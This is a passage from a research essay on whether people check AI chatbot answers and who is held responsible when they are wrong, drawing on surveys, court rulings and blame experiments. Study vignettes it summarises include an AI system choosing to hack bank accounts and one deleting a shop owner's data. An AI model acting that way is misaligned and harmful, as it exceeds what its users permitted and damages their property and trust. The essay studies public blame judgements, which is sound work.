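The Reuters Institute's survey is difficult to reconcile with Pew's tracking data, although the institute describes the two as broadly in line. If everyone sees the same number of summaries, and only the third of people who answered "always" or "often" ever click on the links, that third would have to click on about 3% of the summaries they see to produce an overall rate of 1% (0.33 × 0.03 ≈ 0.01), which hardly anyone would call "often". Even if clicks on ordinary results count too, this group would be clicking only about a quarter of the time.

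Some of the gap may have causes other than people overstating how often they check. The survey counts people while the records count searches, so a few people who search very often and rarely click can lower the second figure without affecting the first. Many searches also need no follow-up, such as one for a shop's opening hours, and people asked about their habits probably think of the searches that mattered to them. The survey also covered six countries, while the records covered only one.

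People may also exaggerate how often they click on sources. In its 2026 work on chatbots and news, the Reuters Institute warns that survey answers about clicking suffer from poor recall and the tendency to give socially desirable responses. If people overstate their clicking to look careful, that is weak evidence about norms, because it would mean they expect others to approve of looking at the sources. But poor memory would produce the same overstatement, and nobody has separated the two causes.

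Newer records show a similar pattern for news. According to *Surviving the clickpocalypse*, a blog post by the marketing software company Scrunch, about 20% of news searches with a Google AI Overview lead to a click on a publisher's site, compared with about 30% of those without one. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because Google decides which searches get an overview. If overviews appear mostly where a short answer is enough, people would have clicked less on those searches anyway. This could also explain part of the gap between Pew's 8% and 15%.

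Simon reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 57% of respondents across nine countries had seen or engaged with AI-generated search answers or summaries in the past week. People who use AI for information also said they use search engines and news sites less than before. They may be checking answers less, since those are the obvious places to check, or they may only be asking a chatbot first instead of a search engine.

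People report clicking links in chatbots at a similar rate to links in search answers. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a nationally representative UK study say they click through to links. Ipsos carried out the study for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. The AOP has an interest in the subject because publishers lose money when readers don't click, but the 25% figure is similar to the others.

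### How the same clicks give both 4% and 42%

The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report of June 2026 is the source of two very different figures for how many people always or often click through from AI chatbots to the original news sources. One is 4%, and the other, which Tobitt (2026) reports in *Publishing trends for 2026*, is 42%. Both are correct, but they are shares of different groups.

Across the 27 countries and territories where researchers asked the question, 9% of people use chatbots for news. About 42% of these users say that they always or often click through. They make up about 4% of all respondents, a figure that includes people who don't use chatbots for news.

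The same relationship holds in South Korea, where 8% of all respondents, or 56% of those who use chatbots for news, say they always or often click through. These figures imply that about 14% of South Korean respondents use chatbots for news, which fits the Reuters Institute's description of AI use there as above average. The rate among users is much lower in Denmark, at 26%.

The 4% figure helps publishers estimate how many readers chatbots might send them, but it's a poor measure of how careful people are because its base includes people who never asked a chatbot about the news. The figures for search engines (19%) and social media (17%) are also shares of all respondents, so comparing them with the chatbot figure has the same problem. If 45% of people got news from search engines and 42% of them regularly clicked through, the result would be 19%. The gap between 4% and 19% could therefore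 arise even if chatbot and search engine users clicked equally often.

News sites have confused the two groups. PPC Land's *News sites are dying* presents the 4% as a share of chatbot users, which makes these users look about ten times less likely to click than they say they are. NUNS's *2026 Digital News Report*, a summary by a Serbian journalists' association, instead applies the 42% to people whose primary news source is a chatbot, who make up only 1% of respondents. It says that these people both click through and verify the credibility of the news.

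The 42% probably doesn't carry over to chatbot users in general either, because people who get news from chatbots tend to be unusually interested in news. In the Reuters Institute's data, 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. Someone who follows the news closely is likelier to open an article than someone who has asked a chatbot about a household task.

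### Why a click is not a check

People click through from chatbots for reasons other than verification, although the NUNS summary treats clicking and verifying as one activity. When the Reuters Institute asked people who click through why they do it, the most common reason was to get more detail, given by 51% for chatbots, 59% for search engines and 60% for social media. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to say that they clicked to verify the news or to find out more about the source, so doubt seems to play a larger part in clicks from chatbots.

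A reader may also click a link intending to check the answer, but only skim the headline, see that the page is on the right subject and close it. To check the answer, she has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Neither a browsing record nor a question about clicking can show whether she did.

The chatbot may also have taken a false claim from the page it links to, as with bixonimania. A reader who opens that page and notices nothing wrong will become more confident in the false claim.

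Many checks involve no click. A person who reads a leaflet, rings a pharmacist, asks her sister or runs a new search in another browser tab has checked the answer without touching its links, but in the records she would look like someone who simply accepted it. Pew's 1% could therefore be higher or lower than the true checking rate. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many clicks lead to a real comparison and how many comparisons happen elsewhere.

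Some people use chatbots to check other sources. Of those who use chatbots for news, 33% told the Reuters Institute that they ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is.

### Whether distrust makes people check

The evidence that people check AI answers because they distrust them is weaker than one might expect. If distrust did drive checking, a norm of checking might depend on keeping people suspicious, and checking would fade as chatbots earned more trust.

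In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. The Reuters Institute suggests that people who trust the answers may use the links to read further, or that people who click may come to trust the answers because they see that the sources support them. A simpler possibility is that people who distrust an AI answer ignore it and scroll down to the ordinary results. If so, some of the most careful people in the survey would be among those who don't click the links in AI answers.

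Pyae tested the idea more directly by correlating people's trust with their checking. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship in which people check less as they trust more, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Among the 153 participants, the correlation was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Only 37% agreed that they generally trust the chatbot's answers, and they reported about as much checking as everyone else. One participant called the chatbot a "teammate without judgment" but added that you have to double-check with it.

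Pyae concludes that checking is routine for frequent users and can coexist with trust. The data only weakly support so general a claim. Pyae recruited volunteers from technology-oriented online communities. About 70% were students, 56% were aged 18 to 24, and three-quarters came from computing or engineering. Students in these fields have often heard that chatbots make things up, and some will have lecturers who penalise them for such errors. Pyae also measured each attitude with a single question, and random error in the answers pushes correlations towards zero.

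The result is also sensitive to five participants who gave the same answer to all ten rated questions. Someone who ticks "agree" every time says both that they trust the chatbot and that they double-check it, so a few such people can hide a negative relationship. When Pyae removed the five as a test, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Distrust could matter a little, though the interval still includes zero, and even −0.28 would mean that trust accounts for only about 8% of the variation in checking.

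The cost-benefit formula would predict a roughly similar result, a weak relationship between trust and checking. Trust affects only a person's estimate of the chance of error, while the stakes are far higher for a dose of painkiller than for a pancake recipe. A trusting person with a serious question may well have more reason to check than a suspicious person with a trivial one. Pyae asked about trust and checking in general, so the data don't show these differences between questions.

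### An experiment that recorded what people looked up

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied whether trust affects checking when everyone faces the same questions. They recruited 199 people online and gave each of them six multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by a chatbot that displayed its own answer. To make sure participants noticed that answer, the researchers had them wait ten seconds and report which option the chatbot had chosen before continuing. Participants could then consult anything they liked. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited, so the researchers could see how much each person looked up and whether they went to another AI system or to the web.

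The chatbot gave every participant three right answers and three wrong ones, with the questions it got wrong chosen at random. Someone who always accepted its answers would therefore have got half the questions right. One question was which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

Participants' existing views of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, affected whether they checked an answer more than anything about the answer itself did. Some looked things up whatever the question, and tended to assume, wrongly, that the questions were too hard for a chatbot. Others never saw a need to question the chatbot. So people still accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, even though the web was one click away.

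This seems to contradict Pyae, but a difference in stakes could explain it. All six of Yazan and colleagues' questions were trivia, with nothing at stake, so little besides people's attitudes could influence whether they checked. In everyday life the stakes vary from question to question, which may hide the effect of trust. Yazan and colleagues also recorded what people did, whereas Pyae relied on what people said about themselves.

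The experiment probably doesn't show how often people normally check AI answers. Participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered, right or wrong, so anyone who cared only about the money had no reason to check. But they had also installed software that tracked their browsing, which may have made some of them more diligent. Anyone who checked trivia under these conditions presumably did so out of habit or conviction. Nobody else was going to act on the answers, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a social norm about obligations to other people.

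#### What happened when people did check

Consulting another AI system predicted more accurate answers, but searching the web did not. The researchers had planted the wrong answers, so a second chatbot was not especially likely to repeat them. The same check would probably help less with a chatbot's own errors, which a second chatbot may share. Participants also chose where to look, so those who consulted a second chatbot may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as being better at using one.

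*Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one meets, may help explain why web search didn't help. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is the Champawat tigress, an individual tiger, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. A participant who searched for "mosquito deaths" would find plenty of pages that call mosquitoes the deadliest animals on earth. Checking would leave her more confident in the wrong answer because her search terms came from the chatbot's answer.

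Yazan and colleagues cite evidence from outside chatbot research that this can happen. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news articles became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. But Yazan and colleagues' own result doesn't show that anchoring was why web search failed to help. The questions might just have been too obscure.

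Half the participants used a warm chatbot and half a neutral one. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often, even though they could check its answers on the web. This fits Liao and Sundar's finding about conversational assistants.

Checking every claim would be impractical. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate by Joko and colleagues (2025) that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. People therefore have to choose what to check, and in this experiment their choices depended largely on temperament, so they didn't focus their checking on the errors.

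### Checking in health and at work

How often people check trivia answers is a poor guide to how often they check when a mistake could hurt someone. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, described by Yazan and colleagues, participants answered medical questions and were free to consult other sources. Those who had an AI system consulted other sources less often than those without one. Web searches made people less likely to agree blindly with the AI and improved their accuracy, but the people with AI were still less accurate overall than those without it.

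So the AI system seems to have replaced searches that people would otherwise have made. This is a separate problem from trusting a wrong answer, and surveys about checking can't detect it because they don't cover what people would have done without a chatbot. The experiment is limited because participants self-reported whether they had used other sources, and they were answering study questions rather than dealing with a real concern such as a parent's illness.

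People say that they treat health differently. Some respondents told the Reuters Institute that they use an AI answer as a first pass and then compare it with another source, and its researchers noted that trust was conditional, especially for subjects such as health and politics. Of the AI users whom Warren and colleagues surveyed, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident in an answer about health, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and trips. People who want this warning do not necessarily check answers themselves, and they may even hope that the chatbot will decide for them when to check.

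At work, people usually pass an AI answer on to a colleague or client, who may assume that the sender has checked it. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

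The 66% figure measures how many people skip the check, not how often they skip it, so an employee who evaluates nineteen reports out of twenty could still be included. The figure is therefore compatible with the finding that nearly everyone checks some of the time, and the two figures may describe the same people. Pyae's participants reported slightly stricter habits, with 47.7% saying that they always verify work-related output, but most of them were students and may have had coursework in mind.

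Survey respondents also have more reason to hide their own careless work than their employer's failings, so the true share who have skipped a check is probably higher than 66%.

### The reasons people give for checking

A social norm of checking AI answers depends on why people check, and above all on whether they do it for anyone but themselves. Warren and colleagues let their 1,000 respondents choose as many motives as they liked from a list.

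| Reason for double-checking | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| To make sure the information is accurate for their own use | 58.5% |
| To make sure it is accurate before sharing it with others | 52.2% |
| To test how accurate the AI is | 39.8% |
| The subject is important or the stakes are high | 38.9% |

"I don't trust AI very much" was also on the list, but not among the three most common choices. This fits Pyae's finding that people can check what chatbots say without distrusting them in general. The 39.8% who wanted to test the AI may stop checking once they are satisfied with its answers.

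Just over half (52.2%) said that they check information before passing it on. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to the case of the woman and the family chat, and it suggests that many people think about the readers of a message as well as its sender. The other half didn't necessarily forward answers unchecked, since some of them may never share what a chatbot tells them. We also don't know how often the 52.2% check, because someone who had done it only once could truthfully tick the same box as someone who does it every time.

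People may also have different reasons for checking an answer before they share it. One person may not want to mislead her father, and another may not want her brothers to laugh at her. A third may check because everyone in her family does and would be annoyed if she didn't. Only the third is following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. The list had no option for her, because every reason on it concerned the AI, the subject or the person's own wish to be accurate.

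## Who people think ought to check

People's views on who should check a chatbot's answer seem to depend on who stood to lose and who had chosen to use the chatbot. In one survey, nearly everyone put the duty to check on the user. In another, which described a different situation, almost nobody blamed the customer who believed a chatbot. The father of the woman who forwarded the answer about his medicines could cite the first survey to argue that she should have read the leaflet, and she could cite the second to argue that the company behind the chatbot should have made sure the answer was right.

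### A person acting for herself

Most people who use a chatbot for their own purposes accept that checking its answers is up to them. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,500 people in the US and UK. Among chatbot users, 89.5% said that they, not the chatbot, were responsible for checking, though only 29.9% said they checked regularly.

F-Secure sells security software, so it has an interest in portraying users as careless. It also describes the 89.5% inconsistently, in one place as people who accept "full or partial" responsibility and in another as people who say the responsibility is fully or mostly theirs. Someone who thinks she shares responsibility equally with the chatbot's maker would fit only the first description. The safer reading is that about nine in ten users accept at least some responsibility, though some of them may mean only that checking is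 prudent.

People may also judge others differently from themselves. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories in which somebody loses $100,000. They divided the fault in percentages between the victim, the person who had used an AI system, the company that ran it, and the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and the participants divided it again among the other three. These are the victims' average shares in the second round:

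| What happened | What the victim could have done | Victim's share |
|---|---|---|
| A scammer played a man a fake recording of his wife saying she had been kidnapped, and he sent money | Ring his wife first | About 20% |
| A man followed an AI diet plan and a fasting tip, both passed on by a friend, and damaged his kidneys | Ask his doctor | 64% |
| An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which leaked it | Send a view-only link | About 10% |
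| An AI system deleted a shop owner's data while fixing his neighbour's website | Back up the data | 41% |

The kidnapping story is the closest to a failure to check, although the husband failed to check a phone call rather than an AI answer. The couple received about 20% of the fault on average, but the answers were divided. In one part of the sample, only 7 of 44 answers gave them between 1% and 20% of the fault, while the other 37 gave them either none or more than 20%.

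Under *comparative negligence*, a court reduces the compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so being 20% at fault would cost the couple $20,000 of their $100,000. They would lose all of it under *contributory negligence*, which denies compensation to a victim with any fault. When Nguyen and colleagues taught participants rules with cut-offs like this one, few changed their findings enough to cross a cut-off.

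Victims got the largest shares in the diet and data stories. In both, participants had read descriptions implying that the victim should have prevented the harm. The dieter had seen a warning to consult a doctor, and the shop owner had promised to manage the server. In the other two stories, participants read that the victim had no special obligation. The shares therefore partly reflect what the researchers wrote, and the stories differ in too many ways to show how much a warning adds to a victim's fault.

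### A person advising a friend

In the diet story, which resembles the family chat, a man asks a fit friend how to lose weight, and the friend passes on a plan from an AI system. Participants put 64% of the fault on the man who followed the advice, which leaves at most 36% for the friend. Most assigned no fault to the company behind the AI system (49 of 54 answers in one part of the sample).

We can't conclude from this story that people mostly excuse someone who forwards an unchecked answer, because the AI system's plan was safe and the harm came from the friend's own suggestion to add a weekly 24-hour fast. The friend had also passed on the system's warning that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor. The man knew he had such a condition but had never told his friend. To match the woman's case, the AI answer would have to be wrong, and the father would have to receive it without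 a warning and not be hiding anything relevant. Each change would presumably move fault from him to her.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments that varied who chose the harmful act and who carried it out. People in the UK and US read stories in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100. Each group had about 50 to 85 people. The effect size in the last column is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

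| Who chose the hacking and who did it | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person chose it and the AI did it | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| The person asked for money, and the AI chose hacking and did it | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose it and the person did it | 86.5 | 57.2 | 0.73 |
| The AI asked for money, and the person chose hacking and did it | 93.8 | 25.3 | 1.80 |

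When a person makes an innocent request and something goes wrong as the AI system carries it out, people put most of the blame on the AI. But when the AI system gives the instruction and a person carries it out, the person gets more blame, even though the idea came from the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse in a way that an AI system isn't.

Someone who acts on a chatbot's advice, or forwards it, is in a similar position to the person who carries out the AI's instruction. But everyone knows that hacking a bank is wrong, while the woman had no idea that the answer might be false. People would probably blame her less than the hacker, and for failing to check rather than for knowingly doing wrong. None of these experiments measured blame for failing to check.

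### A professional serving a client

Clients pay professionals partly to avoid having to check things themselves. This gives professionals a stronger duty than friends have, and it weakens the excuse that the client could have looked it up. Schneier and Sanders (2026) start from this intuition in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* They point out that a doctor who gives dangerously wrong advice is liable for malpractice, and argue that using an AI system to give the advice shouldn't change that.

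California law is similar. A 2025 act, AB 316, covers civil cases in which someone claims that an AI system harmed them. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that anyone who developed, modified or used the system can't defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. An accountant who passed on a chatbot's wrong tax advice couldn't use that defence. But she could argue that the client was partly at fault, because the act still allows arguments about *comparative fault*. A court might then consider whether the client should have checked the advice. Courts have also penalised lawyers who filed AI-generated citations without checking them.

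There is little survey evidence on who the public thinks should check AI answers. The closest evidence comes from the leaked-novel story in the mock-juror study. On average, participants divided the fault close to the researchers' designed split of 45% for the editor, 45% for the company and 10% for the author. One participant complained that the editor "chose not to do the job as editor" and had handed the work to a system with unclear procedures. This participant first gave the editor 80% of the fault and later all of it.

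The editor was one of a few close friends to whom the author had sent the novel, so this wasn't quite a paid service, and the harm was a leak rather than a wrong answer. Still, the complaint would apply equally to a professional who forwards a chatbot's answer unread, because the client asked for the professional's judgement and didn't get it.

### A company whose chatbot answers customers

People are least likely to blame the user when a company provides the chatbot for its customers. YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who should be most to blame when a company's chatbot gives wrong information. Of these, 54% chose the company using it, 26% the chatbot's developer, 3% the customer and 3% nobody.

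Most people seem to treat a chatbot as another way for a company to speak to its customers. Across all the markets, 71% thought companies should generally be responsible for wrong information from their chatbots, compared with 76% for mistakes by customer service staff and 79% for mistakes on a website. The chatbot figure ranged from 57% in France to 81% in Great Britain.

YouGov asked these questions shortly after an airline's chatbot had been in the news, and that case may have influenced the answers. As Goel describes in *Who Is Liable When the AI Sends the Wrong Answer?*, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal person responsible for its own mistakes. The tribunal member found this argument remarkable and held that Air Canada is responsible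 for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or the chatbot.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to double-check one part of the site against another.

This reasoning fits a company that answers questions about its own prices. Air Canada wrote the fare rules, so it could check the chatbot against them more easily than anyone else. The decision doesn't settle what the customer should have done if he had asked a general chatbot such as ChatGPT about the fares. The airline's website would then have been an independent source and an obvious place to check.

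A German court reached a similar result in May 2026. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had wrongly told people that the clinic's two directors, who go by Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party but allowed an appeal, DLA Piper reports. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic's website had never called the two directors specialists, so a careful patient who compared the chatbot's answer with the website would have found nothing that plainly contradicted it.

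### Why one survey finds 90% and another 3%

F-Secure and YouGov asked about different situations. F-Secure asked people about chatbots they had chosen to use, and offered the chatbot as the alternative to the user. YouGov asked about chatbots that companies had chosen for their customers, and its list of answers included two companies. A person could sensibly give the popular answer to both questions. She may think she ought to check what ChatGPT tells her about baggage allowances, and still blame an airline whose own chatbot gets them wrong.

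F-Secure also asked about a duty, whereas YouGov asked who was *most* to blame after something had gone wrong. Someone who thinks the customer is 30% to blame and the company 70% would choose the company. The 3% leaves out everyone who thinks the customer should have checked but blames the company more.

The answers a survey lists can affect whom people choose, and Carro and Lagnado have some experimental evidence for this. In one of their studies, they added the AI system's developer to the story. In the version where the user had innocently asked for money, the developer had skipped safety tests and the user had left the system unsupervised. Although leaving it unsupervised was a new reason to criticise the user, participants rated the user as less responsible than in the version without a developer. Their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. People seem to blame the user less when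 a company is also at fault, so a survey that doesn't mention one will probably find more people who say users should check.

Taking an option away also changes the answers. In the first round of the mock-juror study, 36% of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one story. Three of them happened to give the same answer about the leaked novel: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. When they could no longer blame the AI system, they did different things with its 15%:

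| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Shared it out in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when fault assigned to the AI system ends up with the victim or the user instead of the company. It happened in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system (73%). This count includes people who only divided the fault proportionally, as in the middle row. Without them, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%). So some people who say "it's the AI's fault" don't mean it's the company's, and if pressed, they would put part of the blame on the user or even the victim.

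Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports on a March 2026 poll in which 1,000 US adults ranked four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content made by AI. Only 12% ranked the platform that carried the content as most responsible. Harmful political content is very different from a wrong answer about a flight, but people may well hold a company more responsible for what its own chatbot tells customers than for AI content that somebody else posts on its site.

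### Notices that tell users to check

AI companies tell users to do the checking. ChatGPT, for example, has long displayed a warning near its text box that it can make mistakes and that people should check important information. Most chatbot companies also require users to accept terms of use, which Aaronson and Moreno (2026) describe as a contract that sets guidelines for how users should behave.

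A notice can warn people that answers are sometimes wrong. It can also assign them the duty to check, which the company can later point to. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, illustrates this second use with a friend who confidently gives you directions to a new restaurant that isn't on any map yet, adding that he is only human and nobody is perfect. The directions turn out to be completely wrong, and he says he isn't responsible because you should have double-checked.

 

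The friend's caveat applied equally to every turn he described, so it didn't help identify the wrong one, and there was no map to check the directions against. A standing notice under a chatbot's answers has the same weakness. It applies equally to the recipe and the medicine dose, and it appears whether the answer is right or wrong.

A notice also reaches only the person who uses the chatbot. The woman may have accepted the terms and seen the warning, and the notice may have given her a duty to check. But her father saw only her message, so the notice didn't warn him.

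Google tried to rely on users' duty to check when two publishing companies took it to court in Munich. Its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, had linked the companies to subscription traps and other dubious practices. Google argued at the hearing that users could follow the links and knew they shouldn't blindly trust information from AI. The court rejected this argument on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). It accepted that users might be able to check, but held that whoever makes a statement doesn't normally escape liability just because others can disprove it.

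The court compared the overviews to newspaper headlines. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overviews also made sense on their own and contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check them. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open every link.

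A more prominent warning would weaken only one part of this reasoning, because the people harmed were the publishers, who could not make strangers check what they read. The ruling is a temporary injunction, and Security Management reports that Google announced an appeal. In a statement quoted by The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify."

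### The argument that users owe the check

Google's defence is a short version of a more general argument, which runs as follows:

1. Users can foresee that some answers will be wrong.
2. Users can detect the wrong answers by checking.
3. Checking costs users less than preventing the errors would cost the maker.
4. So users, and not the maker, owe the check.

**Foreseeing errors.** Most users have encountered chatbots' mistakes. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% had received false or inaccurate information in the previous month. But users can know that some answers are wrong without knowing which ones to doubt, and the maker can foresee errors at least as well. When Carro and Lagnado described a developer who had found a danger in testing and released the system anyway, participants thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm than the user who had ordered the hacking.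 Users and makers both have a reason to act on the errors they can foresee, so foreseeability alone can't justify placing the duty on users.

**Detecting errors.** The woman could have found the mistake in a leaflet, but many AI answers have no such source to check against. In F-Secure's survey, the most common reason for not checking was the lack of a reliable source (37.5%), compared with 19.2% for the time it takes. Links don't always help either. The Decoder describes an analysis by the startup Oumi of Google's AI Overviews with the Gemini 3 model, which found that 91% of answers were correct but that the linked sources didn't support 56% of the correct ones. A user who followed those links might have rejected true answers.

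This objection limits the duty to check but doesn't remove it. People have no duty to check an answer when they have no means of doing so, but someone who had the leaflet in the kitchen drawer still did.

A single check costs little, but users don't know in advance which answers are wrong, so they have to check the right ones too. If 2% of answers about doses are wrong and each check takes $1.50 worth of someone's time, users spend about $75 on checking for every wrong answer they receive. They also repeat one another's work. If a chatbot's maker could correct a particular error for $100,000, the correction would cost less than users' checks once more than about 67,000 people asked the question. Checks by a million people would cost $1.5 million, while checks by a hundred would cost $150.

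The maker is therefore better placed to check answers to common questions, and the user to check answers to rare ones. It also matters who has the relevant facts. The woman knows which tablets her father takes and how badly a mistake could hurt him, and the chatbot's maker usually doesn't. An airline knows its own fares. In the Munich case, the court held that Google could have compared its overview with the pages behind it. Google hadn't done so even after the publishers told it about the false statements.

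Schneier and Sanders also object that if companies could escape liability by blaming the AI system, they would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with cheaper systems that nobody is accountable for. Making companies liable gives them a reason to reduce errors, and if some products then become unprofitable, Schneier and Sanders are content to lose them. That would also hurt users, who would lose answers that are usually right and that they could have checked when it mattered.

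Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that only one party can owe the duty. The law often allows for more than one, since comparative fault lets a court divide responsibility between several people. The public also seems to think responsibility can be shared. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Amel Bourdoucen, a researcher at F-Secure, goes further than most of the users she surveyed. She argues that the responsibility belongs to the people who build these tools, and that a system that sounds confident whether or not it is right should have to show its uncertainty.

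The woman would still have a duty to her father even if the chatbot's maker had a duty too. She might fairly complain that the chatbot should have warned her, but her father would have an equally fair complaint if she sent him its answer without opening the leaflet.

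## Whether people believe that others check

People can think that someone should check an AI answer and still expect that they won't. The most direct measure of such expectations is about journalists. In June and July 2025, the Reuters Institute asked about 2,000 people in each of six countries how often they think journalists check that AI output is correct or of a high standard before publishing it. On average, 33% said "always" or "often". The figure was lowest in the UK (25%) and highest in Japan (42%) and Argentina (44%).

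The 33% is the share of people who chose one of the top two answers, not an estimate of how many editors check. The other 67% don't all think editors are careless. Some presumably think that editors check sometimes, and others don't know. In the same survey, more than a fifth of people said they didn't know how often most sectors use AI, and it's harder to tell from outside whether anyone checks the output.

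### Editors, or trust in the news

The answers are probably weak evidence of what editors do, since most people, as the Reuters Institute points out, have never seen the inside of a newsroom. The Institute interprets the low figure partly as cynicism about the news media. Among people who strongly trust the news in their country, 57% think that journalists always or often check, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrust it.

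That gap has other possible explanations. Believing that editors check may make people trust the news more. The two groups may also read different outlets, and each could be right about the outlets it reads. In the same survey, 43% of people expected large differences in how responsibly outlets will use AI, while 28% expected small ones. When asked about journalists in general, someone who reads a careful newspaper has to either average it with the websites she avoids or ignore those websites.

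The country figures also seem to reflect general attitudes to AI. People in Japan and Argentina, who were more positive about editors, were also more positive than the others about nearly everything else to do with AI. But Argentines were the most likely to suspect that AI use was going unlabelled. About 30% of them, twice the six-country average, said they always or often come across news stories that they think were made with AI but not labelled. Someone can believe both that editors check AI text for mistakes and that they hide where it came from.

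Opinions had moved little since 2024. The figure fell by 3 points in the US and rose by 3 in Japan and Argentina, changes just above the 2 points or less that the Reuters Institute doesn't treat as meaningful. Denmark's rise was larger, at 6 points. The institute suggests that Danish publishers' efforts to promote their responsible use of AI may have caused it. If so, people changed their minds about what editors do because of what publishers told them, without seeing any checking themselves.

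The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey supports the view that these answers are largely about character. People were pessimistic about the use of AI by news media, governments and politicians, and notes on the report attribute this to perceived dishonesty. Readers who doubt an editor's honesty, and not just her skill, may expect her to skip the check rather than do it badly.

The doubters may be right. Without a record of how often editors check, nobody can tell whether 57% or 19% is closer to a sensible level of belief. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, in which 20 media managers explain how they are changing their workflows, describes human oversight as increasingly under pressure.

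Whether readers believe an editor has checked a text affects how much they need to check it themselves. Suppose that 5% of the claims in an AI-written draft are wrong, and an editor who checks them would catch nine out of ten errors. A reader who is sure that the editor checked should expect about 0.5% of the published claims to be wrong, while one who is sure that nobody checked should expect 5%, and so should expect to find ten times as many errors by checking.

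Under a social norm, people are more willing to check if they believe that others like them do. Believing that an editor checks has the opposite effect, because she sees the AI system's output before the reader does, and the reader can reasonably leave the job to her. Likewise, the father in the family chat has less reason to read the leaflet himself if he believes that his daughter read it.

### Comfort with AI-made news

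People are only slightly more comfortable with AI-made news when a human oversees it. In the 2025 survey, the Reuters Institute asked people how comfortable they were with news produced in four ways. The table shows the average share who said they were comfortable with each.

| How the news is made | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
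| Mostly by a human, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a human journalist | 62% |

The 2026 figures were 12% for news made entirely by AI, 19% with human oversight and 67% for news made by humans. The new survey added three countries, and the institute ignores differences as small as 2 points, so we can't conclude anything from the change from 21% to 19%. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports that people preferred human involvement in every country surveyed.

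If people mainly worried about errors and believed that oversight removes most of them, oversight should have raised comfort by more than 9 points. Perhaps they don't believe that oversight removes most errors. "Some human oversight" could mean that an editor verifies every name and number or only glances at the headline, and a person who doubts that journalists check will probably imagine the latter.

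But much of the discomfort seems to be about things that checking can't fix. About 55% of people were comfortable with AI correcting an article's spelling and grammar, but only 19% with an artificial presenter or author. Neither a human nor an artificial presenter makes factual errors when reading out a verified script. Abu-Fadel also notes that discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion, where readers presumably want to know what a person thinks.

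The 2025 survey also asked people to compare news made mostly by AI, with some human oversight, to news made entirely by a journalist. The share who expected the mostly AI-made news to be cheaper to produce was 39 percentage points larger than the share who expected it to be more expensive. But even with human oversight, the share who expected it to be less trustworthy was 19 points larger than the share who expected it to be more trustworthy.

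The jump from 21% to 43% is harder to explain, because a human can catch mistakes in both cases. People may care who is in charge. Or they may think that a journalist who reported the story herself will notice the AI's mistakes, while one who only reads the finished text may not. The survey doesn't show how many people thought this.

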